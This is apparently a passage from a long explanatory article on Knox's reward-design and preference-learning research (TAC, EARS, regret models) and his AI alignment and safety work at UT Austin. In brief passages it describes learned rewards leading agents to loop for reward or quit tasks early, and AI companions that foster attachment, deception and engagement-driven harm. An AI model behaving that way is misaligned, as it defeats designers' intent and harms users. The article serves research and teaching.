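Almost all participants (97 per cent) added shaping, although every algorithm on offer could learn the task without it. The study covered only one small task and, unlike driving, that task had a known correct score. Rewards for real tasks are unlikely to be easier to get right, but the percentages would probably differ.

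### Scoring a reward function against a person's ranking

By 2024, Knox was combining diagnosis and design. The outline of his class talk that spring, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, runs from finding misalignment in a reward function to designing an aligned one. A paper he wrote that year with James MacGlashan, who had led the work on COACH, described ways to detect a misaligned reward function. These methods gave only a yes or a no, which does not tell a designer whether a revision has helped.

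The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) replaces that answer with a score from −1 to 1. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced it with Knox and Booth among the co-authors. A person ranks some trajectories, the reward function ranks the same ones by return, and TAC measures how far the two rankings agree:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

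P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate TAC with the same returns of 10, 0 and −50 as in the crash example. They add a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of a safe trip and a 10 per cent chance of a crash, for an expected return of 4. The reward function therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, but a person would probably rank them the other way round. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Because TAC gives every pair equal weight, a fairly high score can hide the disagreement that matters most.

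TAC depends only on rankings, so it does not change if a designer multiplies all the rewards by a positive number. It also does not change under the main provably safe form of shaping, as long as the trajectories in each comparison have the same range of starting points. Computing TAC does not require training an agent. People do have to rank enough varied trajectories to expose the faults, but in Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 trajectories closely tracked scores from 1,200.

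Muslimani and colleagues tested TAC on 11 RL practitioners, who chose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. The practitioners picked the function that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the functions, 93 per cent when they also saw TAC scores, and 95 per cent when they saw both the scores and a chart of the rankings. TAC also cut their reported mental workload from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. They appeared to work faster too, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the timing excluded the work of producing a ranking.

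The experiment favoured TAC in one respect, because the ranking of trajectories came from the same scoring rule that determined which reward function was the better choice. The researchers told participants that a domain expert had made the ranking. The study therefore shows that practitioners can use an accurate ranking when they have one, but it does not test whether a real expert's ranking would be accurate enough. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award for Emerging Topics in Reinforcement Learning at the 2025 Reinforcement Learning Conference, according to Brown CS's *Serena Booth Receives A Reinforcement Learning Conference Outstanding Paper Award* (2025).

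In a follow-up without Knox, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners a harder task, setting the eight weights in a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. The study used the preferences of one of the researchers, who had compared pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each. All participants could see the returns their weights gave to a sample of these clips, and six also saw a TAC score after every change. Agents trained with those six people's final reward functions landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time on average, compared with 20 per cent for the other five people's (p = 0.042). With so few people, the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

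Even with TAC, participants changed the weights an average of 44 times. The researchers therefore developed Soft-TAC, which replaces the count of agreements with a smooth function that a program can maximise directly. On three standard tasks, including Lunar Lander, it did at least as well as the usual way of learning a reward function from preferences. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, it captured distinct driving styles better.

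### Building a reward function from hypothetical choices

TAC helps once a designer has a reward function to score. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, August 2026) starts earlier, with a description of the task in ordinary language. The designer lists objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. Avoiding traffic, for example, is a way of saving time. The designer then chooses a measure for each basic objective, such as trip time in seconds or cost in dollars.

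This usually produces more measurements than the reward function needs, and some overlap because one causes another. Shi and Knox draw the measurements as a network of causes and effects and give each one a score, where lower is better. The designer can leave out a measurement if the chosen ones already account for all its causes. A standard algorithm for finding bottlenecks in networks then picks the sufficient set with the lowest total score.

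The last step sets the weights by asking a person to choose between made-up outcomes. Suppose the reward depends only on time and money. If someone would pay $4 to save ten minutes, a minute is worth at least 40 cents to them. If they would not pay $8, it is worth less than 80 cents, and the next question can be about $6. With more measurements, each answer still rules out part of the space of possible weights, and the algorithm picks a question that cuts through the middle of what remains. The number of questions grows only a little faster than the number of measurements. Unlike the 2021 proposal to price everything in money, this method takes the trade-offs from a particular person.

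Shi and Knox present the process and its theory but do not test it on people. The guarantees assume that a weighted sum can represent what the person wants and that the person answers consistently. Since each answer permanently rules out some weights, one careless answer could exclude the right ones. The selection step can also end up rewarding a method instead of an outcome, a risk Knox had identified in driving. Replacing an outcome with its causes avoids having to measure the outcome, but if the network of causes is incomplete, the agent may learn to produce the causes without the outcome.

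Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and Emma Brunskill of Stanford published a related method with Knox in September 2026, in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. The method, EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification), is for tasks in which trying things out is slow or dangerous. The approach of Christiano and colleagues needs people to compare examples of an agent's behaviour, including bad behaviour. A government choosing lockdown rules, for example, cannot let several pandemics go badly to collect such examples.

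EARS begins with a conversation between two language models, one playing a person with a stake in the task and the other a facilitator. They agree on a few measurable features, write code to compute each one and guess its likely range of totals. For a pandemic, the features might include the share of people in a critical condition and the strictness of the rules. EARS then makes up trajectories by picking random totals within those ranges. It selects a pair whose order is still uncertain, gets a preference between the two, and repeats. To keep the choices simple, the two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features. Finally, it finds feature weights that fit the preferences.

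The researchers tested EARS in simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin treatment for diabetes and autonomous vehicles on a motorway. Each simulation had two target reward functions for EARS to recover, and the researchers used TAC to measure its success on 500 simulated trajectories. The obvious alternative, asking a language model to write the reward function directly, often worked badly, even when the model had a very detailed description of the target.

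In the most practical version of the test, a language model read a realistic description of what a person might want and supplied all the preferences. For an insulin target that put health risks first, EARS scored 0.85, compared with 0.27 for a reward function that a language model wrote directly from the same description. EARS improved little on directly written reward functions that already did well (0.74 against 0.68 on a pandemic target), and it did worse on one traffic target. It also needed far more calls to the language model.

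In another version, the preferences came from the target reward functions. EARS needed no more preferences than methods that learned from real simulator trajectories, and often fewer. But the target functions could not score made-up trajectories directly, so the researchers fitted a substitute to the same 500 trajectories they later used for evaluation. That may have made EARS look better than it would on new trajectories. The tests with language-model preferences avoid this problem.

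None of these experiments used human preferences, and the researchers did not train agents on the finished reward functions to see how they would behave. Some of the made-up trajectories may also be physically impossible, such as a pandemic with no restrictions and almost no illness. A language model will choose between two such trajectories, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can do so meaningfully and propose a study with domain experts to find out.

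## How people form preferences, and alignment work at UT Austin, 2022 to 2026

Most methods that learn a reward function from people's choices use the same preference model as Christiano and colleagues, which compares the total rewards of two segments, or short pieces of a trajectory. If S is a segment's total, the probability that a person prefers segment A to segment B is

P(A over B) = logistic(S(A) − S(B)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

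Equal totals therefore give an even chance.

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues objected that this rule ignores what is about to happen when a clip ends. Suppose one clip ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, while another shows a car escaping such a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape reduces the reward within its clip, so the rule favours the car that is about to crash. Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, then at UT Austin, contributed equally with Knox, and the other co-authors were Booth, Niekum, Stone and Allievi.

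### Regret as an explanation of people's choices

Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge the quality of the decisions in a segment. The regret of a segment is how far it falls short of what the best possible behaviour would have achieved from the same start. In a task without chance events,

regret = V(start) − (S + V(end))

where V is the highest return the agent could still collect from a situation. The regret preference model keeps the logistic function but applies it to regret, R:

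P(A over B) = logistic(R(B) − R(A))

For example, an agent is three steps from a goal worth 10, and each step costs 1. Going straight there gives the highest possible return, 7. Segment A moves two steps closer and segment B moves two steps away. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. After A, the agent can still collect 9, so the regret is 7 − (−2 + 9) = 0. After B, it can collect only 5, so the regret is 7 − (−2 + 5) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose A about 98 per cent of the time.

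When outcomes depend partly on chance, regret compares each action with the best one available at the time, regardless of what happens next. Buying a lottery ticket therefore has the same regret whether the ticket wins or loses.

Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited regret-based preferences are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the original. Preferences based on total reward may not be enough. If two segments have the same length, adding 2 to the reward for every step raises both totals equally and leaves the predicted choice unchanged. But that addition could change a reward of −1 per step to +1, and an agent that should have hurried to the goal would then do better to avoid it.

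To find out how people choose, the researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The participants learned to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid, with rewards expressed in dollars. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, including anyone who preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

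The average prediction error (cross-entropy loss, where lower is better) was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to average probabilities of roughly 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the choices people actually made. The regret model predicted better but still left much of people's behaviour unexplained.

The difference mattered more when the researchers used the preferences to learn a reward function. With about 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the usual model, but with about 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the usual model, and without those pairs it led to driving that was worse than random. But the human evidence comes from a single simple task, and the researchers had taught the participants what to value.

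### When an algorithm assumes the wrong model

Methods that assume people choose by summed reward work well, which is puzzling if people do not choose that way. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, including Anca Dragan of UC Berkeley, offered an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023).

An action's optimal advantage is its regret with the sign reversed, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for anything worse. In the example above, the first step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and the first step away has one of −2. An algorithm that assumes people choose by summed reward assigns each action a number so that the totals predict their choices. If people instead choose by regret, the numbers that fit are advantages, so the algorithm learns advantages and treats them as rewards.

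If the algorithm learns the advantages perfectly, the mistake does not harm the final behaviour. The best action in every situation earns 0 and all others earn less, so an agent that maximises these numbers behaves as people wanted. It also learns faster than with the original rewards, because each number already reflects an action's later consequences. But RL is unnecessary, since the agent could just take the action with the highest advantage.

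The harm comes from errors in the learned numbers. Comparisons between segments of equal length do not fix the overall level of the numbers, so those for the best actions may end up slightly above or below 0. If they are above 0, the agent may be able to collect reward forever by looping, as Knox and Stone had found with human reward in 2012. If they are below 0, every step gives negative reward, and the agent may end the task as soon as it can, even when it should carry on.

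Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations in small grid worlds to compare treating the advantages as rewards with acting on them directly. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the total for the most rewarding loop correctly predicted which approach would do better. Adding steps with zero reward after the end of a task, which gives the numbers a reference point, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

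The same analysis changes the interpretation of how developers train chatbots. A conversation has many turns, but the usual method scores each reply on its own, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. If the score is a reward, ignoring later turns needs a justification, and Knox and colleagues write that developers had not given one. If the score is an advantage, it already accounts for the reply's effect on the rest of the conversation, so the system can favour the reply with the highest score. The computation is the same either way. Knox and Stone had similarly defended TAMER's discount factor of 0 by arguing that a trainer has already considered an action's consequences. The grid-world experiments cannot show whether people who rate chatbot replies think that far ahead.

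*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) used regret to train a policy without learning a reward function. Knox worked on the method with Niekum and Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford. In a version of RL that also encourages an agent to vary its actions, an action's optimal advantage is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the best policy gives it. The researchers could therefore put the policy's probabilities into the regret model and train the policy by supervised learning, making the actions in preferred segments more likely relative to those in rejected ones. In simulated robot manipulation, the method matched earlier RL-based methods while running 1.6 times as fast with about a quarter of the parameters. With denser preference data, it beat them on five of six tasks.

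### When people are wrong about the best behaviour

To choose by regret, a person has to recognise the best possible behaviour. Knox and colleagues acknowledged this in 2022 and designed the delivery task so that bad driving would be easy to spot but the best route would usually be hard to work out. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider this assumption untenable in many applications, since one reason to build AI systems is to help with decisions that people cannot make well.

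In their example, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly. One clip shows the robot moving left, away from the treasure, and the other shows it moving right, towards the treasure. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, so they pick the left-hand clip because it looks like a shortcut. An algorithm that knows the real layout and assumes the person does too will conclude that something valuable is on the left.

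Marklund and Van Roy instead propose the bootstrapped return, which adds a segment's rewards to the person's own estimate of what will follow, even if that estimate is wrong. The algorithm learns the rewards and the estimates separately, so it can attribute the choice in the example to a high estimate at the left edge without inferring that the person wants the robot to be there. In the earlier example with the goal worth 10, a well-informed person would score A at 7 and B at 3, which gives the same 98 per cent prediction as regret does.

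Marklund and Van Roy proved that rewards learned this way reflect the person's goals if a reward function can express those goals and the person compares segments by imagining how each would continue. The method also recovers suitable rewards if people choose by summed reward, or if they choose by regret and have correct beliefs, so its assumption about how people choose is the safer one when they may misunderstand a task. The delivery study cannot show whether this assumption describes people better, because Knox and colleagues used the true best policy to calculate what would follow each segment and did not measure what participants expected.

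### Changing how people answer

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the mismatch by making people's choices fit a chosen model. They wanted to change how people turned their goals into choices without changing the goals themselves. All participants first learned the rewards in the delivery task. In three studies, the researchers then displayed each segment's total reward or regret, taught people to calculate it, or changed the question they asked.

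| Intervention | Target model | People with / without it | Did choices move towards the model? | Did it help reward learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the figure | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Display the figure | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Teach the calculation | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Teach the calculation | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
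| Change the question | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| Change the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |

The last column is based on the researchers' reading of performance curves, without a statistical test. Displaying the figures is only a proof of concept, because calculating them requires the reward function, which nobody knows in practice. Changing the question is much easier. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives asked which path had better immediate outcomes or reflected better decision-making.

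Two follow-up experiments, with ten people per group, had weaker results. In one, people learned to use a model in the delivery task and then compared segments from a different game. Training in summed reward carried over to the new game (p < 0.01), but training in regret did not, perhaps because calculating regret and then learning another game was tiring. Even so, untrained people's choices fitted the regret model better than trained people's choices fitted the summed-reward model, which supports the 2022 finding. The other follow-up added tunnels that moved the van to a random place. Neither of the two reworded questions significantly shifted people towards its intended model, though one unexpectedly shifted people towards the regret model.

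The studies show that the wording of a question and the training of raters can change what an algorithm learns. Outside the laboratory, nobody can look up a person's reward function, so it would be harder to tell whether a new question had clarified what people wanted or distorted it.

### Alignment posts and public views

According to UT Austin, Knox has since 2023 also led the AI Alignment and Safety theme of Good Systems, the university's programme on ethical AI, alongside his research post. The university's *Cross-Cutting Themes* lists three strands of work: a methodology for aligned reward functions, harmful traits of AI companions, and a recommender system that helps people use their devices as they intend.

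Knox also leads the AI+Human Objectives Initiative (AHOI) with the linguist Kyle Mahowald and the philosopher Harvey Lederman. According to UT Austin's *The AI+Human Objectives Initiative*, the group aims to build a community of researchers who want advanced AI's effects on society to match human goals and values, and it emphasizes how AI agents make decisions. Its 13 faculty members include economists, philosophers and computer scientists, among them Stone and Scott Aaronson.

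On 17 November 2025, UT Austin announced a grant to AHOI from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures, a foundation that gives on its recommendation, records a grant of $885,000 over two years to UT Austin for AI safety research and field-building led by Knox and the philosopher Christian Tarsney. Open Philanthropy lists the same sum. Neither entry names AHOI, but the recipient, purpose and length match the announcement, and Tarsney is on AHOI's faculty.

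Knox explains on his Future of Life Institute page why he is concerned about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. He expects AI to have immense effects, good and bad, and fears that misalignment will become more dangerous as systems grow more capable and act more independently. He calls helping people communicate what they want to AI "a moral imperative" and gives the reward functions for driving as an example of what can go wrong. The example shows that experts can badly misstate what people want, but not how likely a catastrophe is, and Knox gives no estimate. He also criticises computer scientists for making mathematically convenient assumptions about people without checking them, and presents his use of psychology and economics as a way to correct this.

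He applies the same criticism to social media feeds in an interview for Wolman (2025), in *Cross-Cutting Edge*. Designers of recommendation algorithms often assume that people click on whatever is most valuable to them. As with summed reward, they have reused this psychological model without asking whether it is accurate. Knox argues that people often click because something tempts them or because they know too little about it beforehand, so an algorithm that maximises engagement serves them low-quality, addictive material that they later regret.

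An assistant that Knox helped develop asks people what they intend to do on their computer, then uses a language model to check their screen and nudge them when they go off task. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a three-week trial in which 22 participants were off task 10.4 per cent of the time with the assistant and 16.6 per cent with a simple reminder (p < 0.001), although a language model also made those estimates.

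Knox also told Wolman that academic research and the AI-safety movement would both benefit from more contact. Much of the AI-safety field developed outside universities, and it has been strongly influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Knox wants AHOI to connect the two communities.

### Harmful traits of AI companions

In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), Knox, Bradford and colleagues examined chatbots, toys and other systems that people bond with as they would with a friend, partner or relative. The team included researchers in computer science, communication, psychology, law and English. They collected traits from real incidents, expert discussions and science fiction, and kept those they found plausibly harmful. They then linked each trait to possible causes, such as commercial incentives or training a system to maximise engagement,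 and to harms such as reduced autonomy, deception or worse relationships with other people. One possible cause is designing a character so that users suspend disbelief about its emotions and desires, which is close to what Knox had worked on at Google.

A companion counts as harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would be without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. The researchers call the causal links speculative and offer each one as a hypothesis to test, for example in a randomised trial. Their work does not show how common or serious the harms are.

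They analyse four traits in detail and discuss 14 others briefly:

- The relationship has no natural endpoint.
- The company can discontinue the product, and users may grieve for it.
- The companion shows high attachment anxiety, for example by saying that it fears abandonment.
- The companion makes people feel protective towards it.

To illustrate the lack of an endpoint, the researchers quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the chatbot if they could no longer talk to it. Other users said they felt guilty about deleting or neglecting theirs. Giving companions a limited lifespan might not help, since children in the 1990s were upset when their Tamagotchis, pocket-sized digital pets, died of neglect. But some well-raised Tamagotchis found a partner and left, and Knox and colleagues suggest that a happy departure like this could make it easier for people to let a companion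 go.
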